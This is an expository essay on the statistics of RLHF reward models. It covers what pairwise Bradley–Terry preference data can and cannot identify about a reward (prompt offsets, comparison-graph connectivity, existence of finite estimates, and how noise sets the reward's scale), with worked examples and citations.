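# Which Features of a Learned Reward Are Identifiable from Pairwise Preference Data

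## Preference data, reward models and what it means to identify something

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of chat assistants use it to turn a language model that only continues text into one whose answers people like. The training requires a number for the quality of each answer. People find such numbers hard to give, but they can much more easily pick the better of two answers. So developers collect these choices and fit a *reward model* to them. This is a function r(x, y), usually a fine-tuned language model, that gives a number to response y for prompt x.

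Many reward functions predict exactly the same pairwise choices, and which of them a training run learns has little to do with anyone's preferences. This is a problem only if those functions would lead to different behaviour. To tell whether they would, we need to know what pairwise choices can determine about a reward and what the reward will be used for.

### How choices become a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of a non-expert's time was enough for most of the tasks.

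Language models are usually trained on preference data in three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in statistical terms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people wrote. They then collect comparisons between model responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The survey includes a real labelled pair of answers to the question of who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking the latest sources. The person labelling the pair preferred the second answer. The label records only that preference, so the reward model can't learn from it how much better the second answer seemed, or whether the fact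 or the caveat decided the choice.

Collecting pairs one at a time is slow, so developers often ask for rankings. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model's training set held about 33,000 prompts, and labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Other projects ask labellers how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes five-point and eight-point scales running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a choice between A and B before training.

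To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 into 0.731 and a difference of 2 into 0.881. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. If every pair in the InstructGPT data had the same reward difference and labellers chose independently, a difference of roughly 1.6 would produce the 73% agreement. Real pairs vary from near ties to obvious cases.

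The reward model itself is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. It does not push the gap towards infinity, so long as labellers sometimes disagree: if 73.1% of them prefer one response, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the model predicts exactly 73.1%, which means a reward difference of 1. With unlimited labels, then, the data amount to a table of choice probabilities, one for each pair that people compared, and a reward fits the data perfectly when it reproduces the table.

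### What people do with the reward

A language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each response. The third stage of the recipe, *KL-regularised optimisation*, changes this policy to raise its expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model from the first stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's response probabilities are from those of the reference policy. The reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy will learn to produce badly written responses that receive high rewards.

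Other uses involve no reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n* sampling, a developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the model on the responses it keeps. Lambert describes two ways to choose them: take the top response for each prompt, or take the top responses overall, pooled across prompts. In a made-up example with five prompts and four responses each, the first rule keeps one response per prompt. The second rule, also keeping five, takes two responses from one prompt and none from another. The pooled rule therefore compares rewards for responses to different prompts, which no labeller ever compared.

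### A small example

Suppose a reward function r assigns 2, 1 and 0 to the three responses to prompt A (A1, A2 and A3), and 1.5 and 0.5 to the two responses to prompt B (B1 and B2). A second reward function, r′, adds 5 to both of B's rewards and leaves A's unchanged, so B1 gets 6.5 and B2 gets 5.5.

| Comparison | Difference under r | Difference under r′ | Choice probability under both |
|---|---|---|---|
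| A1 over A2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.731 |
| A2 over A3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.731 |
| A1 over A3 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0.881 |
| B1 over B2 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 6.5 − 5.5 = 1 | 0.731 |

Labellers can make only these comparisons within a prompt, and the two rewards agree on all of them. The loss is therefore the same for r and r′ on any dataset. The 5 is a *prompt offset*, a term C(x) that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every difference.

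Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives an example in which offsets appear even though nobody added them. The prompts are the states of an engine, low or high mileage, and the responses are to keep it or replace it. Rawat computes the best KL-regularised policy for a known reward, then recovers a reward from that policy. The recovered rewards are 0.76 too low in the low-mileage state and 0.10 too high in the high-mileage state, but the difference between keeping and replacing is correct in both.

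Language-model preference data consist of many separate sets of responses, one per prompt, and a different constant can be added to the rewards in each set without changing the predicted preferences. Textbooks often mention only one constant added to all rewards, which is correct for a single set of items that people compare with one another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular method for training on preferences without a separate reward model, gives the more general result that two rewards are equivalent if they differ by any function of the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted the InstructGPT reward by a single number so that the human-written answers scored zero on average. This shift fixes only the overall level. In the example, it would move all five rewards by the same amount and leave B as far above or below A as before.

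### Identification, estimation and coverage

Data of a given kind *identify* a quantity if every reward that fits an infinite amount of such data gives that quantity the same value. Rewards that fit the data equally well form an *equivalence class*. In the example, r and r′ belong to the same class. Choices within prompts identify the difference between B1 and B2, which is 1 throughout the class. They do not identify the reward of B1, which is 1.5 under one reward and 6.5 under the other, or the difference between A1 and B1, which changes sign from 0.5 to −4.5.

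The definition specifies infinite data to exclude *estimation error*, a more familiar problem. If a hundred labellers compare B1 with B2, about 73 should choose B1, but the count could easily be 69 or 78, and the fitted difference would then be 0.80 or 1.27 instead of 1. More labels reduce this error, and with ten thousand the standard error of the difference is about 0.02. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs that maximum likelihood, the method behind the loss above, recovers the true parameters when the choices follow Bradley–Terry. Those proofs first need a convention to fix the constant, because no number of labels can distinguish 1.5 from 6.5.

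*Coverage* is a separate issue. If labellers never see A3, its reward could be −40 or 40 and the fit would be just as good. The trained network still outputs a number for A3, based on its resemblance to responses that labellers did see. That number may be sensible, but the data can't confirm it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise distinguishes the zero level, which is arbitrary for each prompt, from values away from the labelled data, which are "learned rather than observed". Reward differences are meaningful only between responses connected in the *comparison graph*, whose nodes are responses and whose edges join the pairs that people compared, according to an appendix to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences.

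The prompt offset is in a sense also a coverage problem, since it exists only because nobody compared A1 with B1. In the graph, A's responses and B's responses form two unconnected groups. The usual procedure could quickly fill the gap for A3 by showing it to labellers, but it would never compare A1 with B1, however long it ran, because it always asks about two responses to the same prompt. Closing that gap requires a question that compares responses to different prompts.

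### When the data are enough

Failing to identify the reward does not always matter. Someone who only wants the best response to each prompt gets A1 and B1 from either reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turned this observation into a general test of whether the ambiguity matters for a given use.

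Their first step is to treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data this reward would produce. For preference data, f(r) is the full table of choice probabilities. Their second step is to treat an application in the same way, as a function g that takes a reward and returns whatever the user wants from it, such as a trained policy or a ranking. Each function sorts all possible rewards into groups. Under f, two rewards share a group if they produce the same data, so the group holds every reward that a learner might end up with. Under g, two rewards share a group if they give the same result, so the group holds every reward that would serve the user equally well. The data suffice for the application when

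f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂), for all rewards r₁ and r₂.

Each group under f then lies inside a single group under g, and it doesn't matter which of the fitting rewards training produces.

Let g be the single best response among all five in the example. Under r it is A1, with a reward of 2, and under r′ it is B1, with a reward of 6.5. The two rewards give the same preference data but different results. This one pair is enough to prove that preference data do not suffice for this application. Proving that data do suffice is harder, because every pair of rewards that give the same data must also give the same result. This requires a description of the whole equivalence class, which is why much of the theory consists of listing the transformations of a reward that leave the data unchanged.

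In this framework, processing the data cannot add information. Anything computed from the table of choice probabilities is the same for r and r′, so a larger network or a better loss cannot identify the level of B from the same labels. Training may still produce some level for B, but the labels do not determine it.

The test assumes unlimited data and labellers whose choices follow the model, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Its negative results are therefore more robust than its positive ones. If infinite data from a source can't determine a feature of the reward, a finite sample from that source can't either. A positive result means only that the data could determine the feature in principle. A real dataset may be too small to do so, or may come from people whose choices fit no single reward.

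### The questions that follow

In the example, the preference data leave one number per prompt undetermined. This result depends on using the logistic function and on comparing whole responses. If the comparisons are between sequences of actions, the reward at each step can also vary in other ways that the data don't determine.

Adding a prompt-specific offset to the reward does not change which response is best for each prompt, but it can change the ranking when responses are pooled across prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that these offsets also leave the optimal policy in KL-regularised training unchanged. Whether the reward can be safely used in a new environment is a much harder question.

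Some gaps in identification can be closed with more ordinary comparisons, but others need a new kind of label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the reward of each response as having both an average and a spread. Pairwise choices cannot jointly identify the two, but labels that compare a single response with a fixed threshold can, provided there are two different thresholds.

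## What Bradley–Terry comparisons determine within one prompt

If a chain of comparisons links all the responses to a prompt, Bradley–Terry choices determine every reward difference between them and leave only the prompt offset free. The proof also shows what goes wrong when the chain is missing.

### The proof

Adding a prompt offset C(x) to the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, because the offset cancels in every reward difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends that developers judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and not read its raw score as an absolute utility.

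For the converse, suppose that two rewards r₁ and r₂ give the same choice probability for every pair that labellers compared. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so each probability p comes from exactly one reward difference, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)). (This step relies on the logistic noise assumption, which also sets the unit of the reward.) For every compared pair, then,

r₁(x, y) − r₁(x, y′) = r₂(x, y) − r₂(x, y′).

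Let h = r₁ − r₂. Rearranging the equation gives h(x, y) = h(x, y′), so h has the same value at both ends of every edge in the comparison graph, and hence along every path. If the graph for prompt x is connected, meaning that a path joins any two responses, h has a single value C(x) for the whole prompt. Then r₁(x, y) = r₂(x, y) + C(x), which completes the proof.

The same reasoning lets us compute differences that nobody measured. In the earlier example, A1 is 1 above A2 and A2 is 1 above A3, so A1 must be 2 above A3, even if no labeller compares them directly. With unlimited labels per pair, comparing n − 1 pairs is enough to determine all the differences among n responses, as long as those pairs connect all the responses.

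Further comparisons add no information about the reward if Bradley–Terry holds, but they do test whether it holds. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that some reward fits the log-odds if and only if they sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If only 73.1% of labellers preferred A1 to A3, the sum around the triangle would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and no reward could reproduce all three probabilities. Passing this test does not rule out a habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats. If labellers have such a habit, the fitted reward will include it.

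### Responses that no chain of comparisons joins

Take a new prompt D with four responses. Labellers compare D1 with D2, and 88.1% prefer D1. They compare D3 with D4, and 73.1% prefer D3. Those are the only comparisons. The first gives a difference of 2 and the second a difference of 1, but h can now take one value on D1 and D2 and another on D3 and D4, because no path runs between the two groups. Each group has its own free constant. Fixing D2 at 0 uses up one of them, and the other is still free:

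| D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | D1, D3, D4, D2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | D3, D4, D1, D2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −3 | D1, D2, D3, D4 |

All three rewards fit the data perfectly. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data of this kind can determine how two items in different groups rank.

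This ambiguity matters more than a prompt offset, which never changes which response is best. Here the best response is D1 under two of the rewards and D3 under the other, so best-of-n sampling and KL-regularised optimisation both depend on a number that the labels don't determine. In general, if a prompt's responses fall into k unconnected groups, the data leave k constants undetermined. One combination of them is the prompt offset, and the remaining k − 1 affect the ranking.

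In principle, any one of the four comparisons across the groups is enough to determine the missing reward difference. If 18.2% of labellers prefer D2 to D3, the difference is −1.5 and the first row of the table is correct. Rankings such as those collected for InstructGPT avoid the problem for the responses they include, since every response in a ranking is compared with every other.

### When a finite sample gives a finite answer

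With unlimited labels, both responses in a compared pair win some of the time, because the logistic function never reaches 0 or 1. In a small sample, one response may win every time. If ten labellers compare D1 with D2 and each has an 88.1% probability of choosing D1, all ten will choose it in about 28% of such samples. When they do, the loss per label is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the fitted reward of D1 minus that of D2. The loss is 0.313 at d = 1, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10. Because it keeps falling as d grows, no finite d minimises it, and training will push d upwards until the step count, a penalty or the limits of the network stop it.

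The classical condition for a finite solution uses a directed graph, with an arrow from y to y′ if at least one labeller preferred y to y′. A finite maximum-likelihood reward exists, and is unique once a convention fixes the additive constant, exactly when this graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that one can follow arrows from any response to any other. Bong and Rinaldo credit the result to Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) and state the condition equivalently as the requirement that, however one divides the responses into two non-empty groups, each group has at least one win over the other. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), one can fix the constant by setting any weighted sum of the rewards to zero, provided that the weights do not sum to zero. If they did, adding a constant to every reward would leave the sum unchanged, so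 the constant would not be fixed.

When the condition fails, parts of the fit may still be usable. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a procedure that sorts pairs by whether a chain of wins connects them:

| Chains of wins between y and y′ | Fitted probability that y beats y′ |
|---|---|
| In both directions | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
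| Only from y to y′ | 1 |
| In neither direction | Arbitrary |

The bottom row includes responses in separate groups, but it can also arise when the ordinary comparison graph is connected. Suppose every labeller who sees D1 and D2 picks D1, and every labeller who sees D3 and D2 picks D3. The fit then places D1 and D3 infinitely far above D2, and the comparisons don't determine which of the two is better. More labels on the same pairs would fix this, since D2 will eventually win a comparison against each, but they would not help if D1 and D3 were in separate groups. The two problems look the same in a fitted model, but the first is estimation error and the second is a failure of identification.

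A single unlucky label can mislead the policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second a thousand times and with the third only once. The fitted reward gap between the first and third is infinite, in favour of whichever wins that one comparison. The third wins with probability 0.27, and a policy trained on the fitted reward will then settle on it, although its true reward is 0. They propose gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predicted probabilities during training, so that rarely compared pairs have little influence.

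Bong and Rinaldo also ask how likely the condition is to hold once the labels are collected. They weight each edge of the comparison graph by how often labellers compare the pair, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the true choice probability. An evenly matched pair has p(1 − p) = 0.25. A pair with a reward difference of 5 has 0.0066, so about 38 comparisons of that pair count as much as one comparison of an evenly matched pair. They then compute the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the weighted graph. This eigenvalue is zero when the graph is disconnected and grows as the links between its parts get stronger. If it is at least 2 log(d)/n for d responses and n comparisons, a finite solution exists with probability at least 1 − 2/√d.

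Language-model data are far from this regime. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast them with data from a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of competing models. One arena ranked 130 models from over 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, labellers typically compare each response with one other, once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. If a developer fitted a separate score to every response, the fitted difference within each compared pair would be infinite, and the data would not determine the reward of a new response. Reward models can work with so few comparisons because they do not fit a separate score to each response.

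### Rewards that are linear in features

The simplest way to share information between responses is to describe each one by a list of features φ(x, y) and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). In a language model, φ is typically the vector of activations just before the output layer. Liu, Shi and Sun list its length for several models: 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The reward difference is then

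r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = w · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)),

and fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

The identification argument carries over with vectors in place of paths. Replacing w by w + v leaves all the data unchanged exactly when v · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)) = 0 for every compared pair. So the data identify only the part of w that lies in the space spanned by the compared feature differences. They identify the reward difference of a new pair if its feature difference lies in that space. A feature that depends on the prompt alone, such as the prompt's length, cancels in every comparison, so its weight can be anything, as with the prompt offset. Other directions are not identified because of which pairs labellers saw. If the longer response in every pair is also more polite by the same amount, the data determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately,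 so the score of a long, rude response is unknown.

The linear assumption can determine reward differences that the comparisons alone leave open, but it can get them wrong. Let the single feature be length in hundreds of words, and let D1 to D4 have lengths 3, 1, 2 and 1. The comparison of D1 with D2 gives 2w = 2, so w = 1. The comparison of D3 with D4 also gives w = 1. Because the same weight applies to both pairs, the model puts D3 exactly 1 above D2. We supposed, however, that the difference would be 1.5 if labellers were asked to compare them. The model therefore predicts that 26.9% of labellers would prefer D2, when the true figure is 18.2%. We can't detect this error from the two original comparisons, because both fit the model exactly with w = 1.

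Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove an error bound that respects this limit. Under their assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

average over compared pairs of [(ŵ − w) · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))]² ≤ constant × (d + log(1/δ)) / n,

where w now stands for the true weights, d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. The bound measures an error in the weights only by its effect on compared pairs. An error in an unidentified direction has no such effect, so it can be large without violating the bound. If every response to a single prompt has its own feature, the condition for identifying w up to a constant reduces to the connected graph of the original proof.

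Zhu and colleagues' smallest example has one prompt and two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparisons give no information about the first weight. Uncertainty about the first response's reward is therefore unlimited, but uncertainty about how far it exceeds the second's is modest. A cautious algorithm that penalises responses with uncertain rewards will go wrong unless it first subtracts a reference point, such as the features of the second response. Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons n, while the cautious rule's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

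### Neural networks and prompts with one pair each

Many preference datasets have a single pair of responses per prompt. The two responses form a connected graph, which fixes the difference between their rewards. A trained policy will later produce mostly new responses that appear in no graph, so their rewards, like that of the unseen A3, depend on how the network generalises. *ResponseRank* notes that standard training has to learn even the strength of preferences through generalisation.

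Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show how this generalisation works in a simplified case where training changes only the last layer. Let h(x, y) now be the network's internal representation of a response. One small training step on a labelled pair changes the reward of any other response ȳ, to any other prompt x̄, by

η · g · h(x̄, ȳ) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)),

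where η is the step size and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. A label about a recipe can thus raise the reward of a piece of code, if the network represents the code more like the better recipe than like the worse one. The weights themselves move only along differences between the two representations in a labelled pair. In any direction orthogonal to all of these, they keep their starting value, or shrink to zero if training includes a penalty on large weights. The labels have no say in it.

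Many weight vectors score every chosen response above its rejected partner and drive the training loss to zero as they are scaled up, so the likelihood does not determine a single direction. Razin and colleagues use an earlier result to show that gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector that scores every chosen response at least 1 higher than its rejected partner. This direction comes from the algorithm, and a different algorithm could approach another.

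They then tested how much such details matter by training two kinds of reward model on the same pairs, with the same loss and from the same small language models. One kind computes the reward from the representation with a linear last layer. The other is an *implicit* reward model, as in *Direct Preference Optimization*, whose reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the labels always favoured agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the first kind still had 100% accuracy, while the implicit models had about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

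Nobody could have predicted this from the likelihood alone, because both models fitted the training comparisons. The difference came from the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some fitting functions rather than others. Neither bias is better everywhere. In further tests on larger datasets, the explicit models did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but the implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed, such as from general chat to mathematics or code. A developer who trusts a reward model on new responses is relying on its inductive bias, and more labels of the same kind may not reveal a bad one.

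### How strong the connection needs to be

A graph is either connected or it is not, but a graph held together by one rarely used edge will behave much like a disconnected one in any finite sample. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this into a measure that also applies to linear models and neural networks. Let H be the set of rewards that the model can represent, P the distribution of pairs in the training data and Q the distribution of responses on which the reward will be used. Their connectivity degree is

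λ_conn = inf over f, g in H of E_P[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_Q(f − g),

where Δf is the difference that reward f assigns to a pair. The numerator is how much f and g disagree on the compared pairs. The denominator is how much they disagree on the responses of interest, measured as a variance within each prompt so that a prompt offset counts for nothing. The infimum looks for the worst case, two rewards that training data can barely tell apart although they rank other responses differently. If two rewards agree on every compared pair and differ elsewhere by more than an offset, λ_conn is zero.

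For a single prompt with m responses, a free reward for each and a uniform Q, λ_conn equals m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, the matrix that records how often each pair is compared. For the four responses to prompt D, that gives:

| Which pairs labellers compare | λ_conn |
|---|---|
| All six pairs, equally often | 2.67 |
| D1 with each of the others, equally often | 1.33 |
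| D1–D2, D2–D3 and D3–D4, equally often | 0.78 |
| The same three, but D2–D3 only 1% of the time | 0.04 |
| D1–D2 and D3–D4 only | 0 |

The error bound divides by this number. Suppose that the labels follow Bradley–Terry, that H contains the true reward r* and that no reward in H exceeds B in size. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted reward r̂ satisfies

E_Q[(Δr̂ − Δr*)²] ≤ constant × (1/λ_conn) × (1/c_B) × [R(H) + M_B √(log(2/δ)/n)].

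The average squared error in reward differences is at most a complexity term divided by the connectivity. R(H) measures how easily the model could fit random labels on the n training pairs, and M_B is a constant that grows with B. With the same number of labels, the bound is about twenty times looser for the design with the rare D2–D3 comparison than for the evenly spread chain. The factor c_B is the slope of the logistic function at 2B, about 0.105 for B = 1 and 0.00005 for B = 5, so the bound loosens quickly as rewards are allowed to be farther apart.

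A small error in a difference only matters for ranking if it exceeds the true difference. Pukdee and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, on the share of pairs ranked correctly:

accuracy ≥ Pr(|Δr*| ≥ k) − constant × complexity / (k² λ_conn), for every k > 0.

Wide true gaps, which they call margins, help through the first term. Good connectivity helps through the second.

They tested both on synthetic data with 16 items, each a random vector of 128 numbers that served both as a prompt and as a response. A fixed two-layer network produced the true rewards r*, which lay between −1 and 1. To vary the comparisons without changing the reward, they drew rejected responses from a distribution of their choice and chosen responses from the same distribution reweighted by e^(r*). The log-odds of any pair then equal its true reward difference, whichever distribution they choose. Their choices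 ranged from distributions that favoured low-reward responses ("easy negatives") to ones that favoured high-reward responses ("hard negatives"). They trained a network of the same design on each dataset, with five random seeds, and measured its accuracy on pairs drawn uniformly.

Both extremes produced poorly connected comparisons, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lack of a guarantee to the worst-case nature of their measure: low connectivity means that some rewards are hard to learn, though the true one might not be among them. But that would explain good accuracy despite low connectivity, which is the opposite pattern. Narrow margins between scores are a better explanation, and their other experiments support it. When they kept the order of the scores but spaced them evenly,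 the network needed fewer comparisons to reach the same accuracy. When they multiplied all scores by a constant, choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only if the constant was large enough to widen the gaps.

The connectivity values are somewhat uncertain. For a neural network, the researchers had to search for the worst pair of rewards by gradient descent, and if the search misses that pair, the resulting value will be too high. The optimised design also used the true score, which developers collect labels to learn.

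Some common ways of choosing pairs unintentionally lower the connectivity of the comparison graph. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets in which the preferred response is the best of N samples. If the other response is an independent draw, the graph approaches a star as N grows, with the best response at the centre. If the other response is the worst of the N samples, the graph shrinks towards a single edge between the best and the worst. These pairs have wide margins and are easy to label, but they contain less information about the responses in the middle as N grows.

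## Where the scale of the reward comes from

The Bradley–Terry model computes the reward difference between two responses as the log-odds that people choose one over the other. This assumes a particular distribution of noise in people's choices, and the size of every reward difference depends on that assumption. Without noise, choices would show which response is better but not by how much.

### Noise as the unit of measurement

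Suppose every labeller prefers response A1 to A2 and A2 to A3. The rewards 2, 1 and 0 put the responses in the right order, but so do 100, 99 and 0, or 100, 1 and 0. We can't tell from these labels whether A2 is nearly as good as A1 or nearly as bad as A3. If instead 73.1% of labellers prefer A1 to A2 and 88.1% prefer A1 to A3, the reward gap is presumably wider between A1 and A3 than between A1 and A2, because fewer labellers chose A3 over A1.

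*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind this inference. Each response has a fixed utility. A randomly drawn labeller perceives each utility plus a personal bias and picks the response with the higher total. The choice rate is therefore the share of labellers whose biases do not reverse the true gap in utility. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the rate is the logistic function of the gap, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a standard normal distribution, the rate is Φ(gap), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is Thurstone's 1927 model. The function that turns the gap into a choice rate is called the *link function*.

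The spread of the biases serves as the unit of measurement, and the choice of unit is arbitrary. If the biases have scale s, the rate is σ(gap / s):

| Gap | Noise scale s | Gap ÷ s | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 |

A choice rate of 0.731 fits both a reward gap of 1 with noise scale s = 1 and a gap of 2 with s = 2, and collecting more labels can't distinguish them. This is harmless if s is the same for every comparison, because setting s = 1 then only fixes the unit of reward, like choosing metres over feet. But if labellers are twice as noisy on prompt B as on prompt A, a true gap of 2 on B will produce the same choice rate as a true gap of 1 on A.

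The same confound affects measures of label quality. Sun and colleagues calculate how often labels match the true order when the utilities of a prompt's responses follow a normal distribution. In one setting the figure is 67.5%, and it rises to 77.8% if either the labellers' sensitivity to utility gaps or the spread of the utilities doubles.

How much of the reward the choices determine depends on what one is willing to assume about the noise. For prompts whose responses are all connected by comparisons, the possibilities are:

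| Assumption | What choices identify | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Known link, same noise everywhere | Reward differences, in units of the noise | One constant per prompt |
| Unknown link common to all pairs, rich alternatives | Ratios of reward differences | One constant per prompt and one scale for all |
| Unknown link common to all pairs, few alternatives | Order of the reward differences | Any change that keeps that order |
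| No noise | Order of the responses | A separate increasing transformation for each prompt |

### A known link

The choice between logistic and normal noise changes the relative sizes of reward gaps as well as their unit. A preference rate of 73.1% means a reward gap of 1 under the logistic link and 0.62 under the normal one. A rate of 99.3% means gaps of 5 and 2.47. The second gap is therefore five times the first under the logistic link but about four times under the normal one.

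In principle, preference data can be used to identify the correct link, because reward differences are additive. If 73.1% prefer A1 to A2 and 73.1% prefer A2 to A3, the logistic link predicts that 88.1% will prefer A1 to A3, and the normal link predicts 89.1%. Detecting that one-percentage-point difference at two standard errors takes about four thousand labels on the pair A1–A3, even if the other two rates are known exactly. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so developers choose the link by convention.

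### An unknown link common to all pairs

Kallus (2025) drops the convention in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. He assumes that the same increasing function turns reward differences into choice rates for every pair and every prompt, but he leaves its shape otherwise unspecified. A higher choice rate then indicates only that the reward difference is larger.

When the link function, which maps reward gaps to choice rates, is unknown, comparisons among only a few responses constrain the rewards weakly. Suppose three responses have rewards 3, 1 and 0, so the gaps between them are 1, 2 and 3. If the top reward were 10 instead, the gaps would be 1, 9 and 10, in the same order. Any choice rates that fit the first set of rewards would also fit the second, using a link with the same values at 1, 9 and 10 as the first link has at 1, 2 and 3.

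More responses narrow the possibilities, since gaps add up under any reward. Suppose two rewards both fit, each with its own link. Equal choice rates must mean equal gaps under either reward, so there is an increasing function m that converts every gap u under the first reward into the gap m(u) under the second. For three responses with successive gaps u and v, the total gap is u + v under the first reward and m(u) + m(v) under the second. Hence

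m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If this holds for enough values of u and v, the only increasing solutions are m(u) = a · u for a positive constant a. The second reward is then a times the first, plus an offset that depends only on the prompt. Kallus's condition for "enough" is roughly that, for every gap u that occurs and every small gap v, some prompt has three responses whose successive gaps are u and v, and labellers compare all three pairs. The factor a is the same for all prompts because they share the same link function.

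In the running example, 73.1% prefer A1 to A2 and 73.1% prefer A2 to A3. Even without assuming the logistic function, we can conclude that A2's reward is exactly midway between the other two.

Economists and psychologists developed this reasoning as the theory of difference measurement long before language models. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, start from judgements that one gap in preference is no greater than another. From eleven axioms they prove that a utility function represents these judgements and is unique up to a shift and a positive scale. A key axiom requires a third alternative exactly halfway between any two. Repeated halving then divides any gap into quarters, eighths and so on, which turns an ordering of gaps into a measurement. A finite set of alternatives cannot satisfy this axiom unless all of them are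 equally preferred. Suppes and Winet illustrate their theory with six household appliances and admit that six are too few, though adding more would come closer to satisfying it.

*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) traces how choice probabilities became one way to obtain such judgements. On this approach, w is further above x than y is above z if people choose w over x more reliably than y over z. Language models can generate a huge number of responses, so the alternatives may be rich enough in principle. But a dataset with one pair per prompt contains no set of three responses on which gaps could add up, so the straightness of m has to come from how the network generalises.

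### No noise at all

With noiseless labels, any increasing transformation of the rewards fits the data equally well, and the transformation can differ between prompts. Economists call a utility function *ordinal* if only the order of its values is meaningful, and *cardinal* if it is fixed up to a shift and a positive scale. Bradley–Terry rewards are cardinal only because the labels are noisy.

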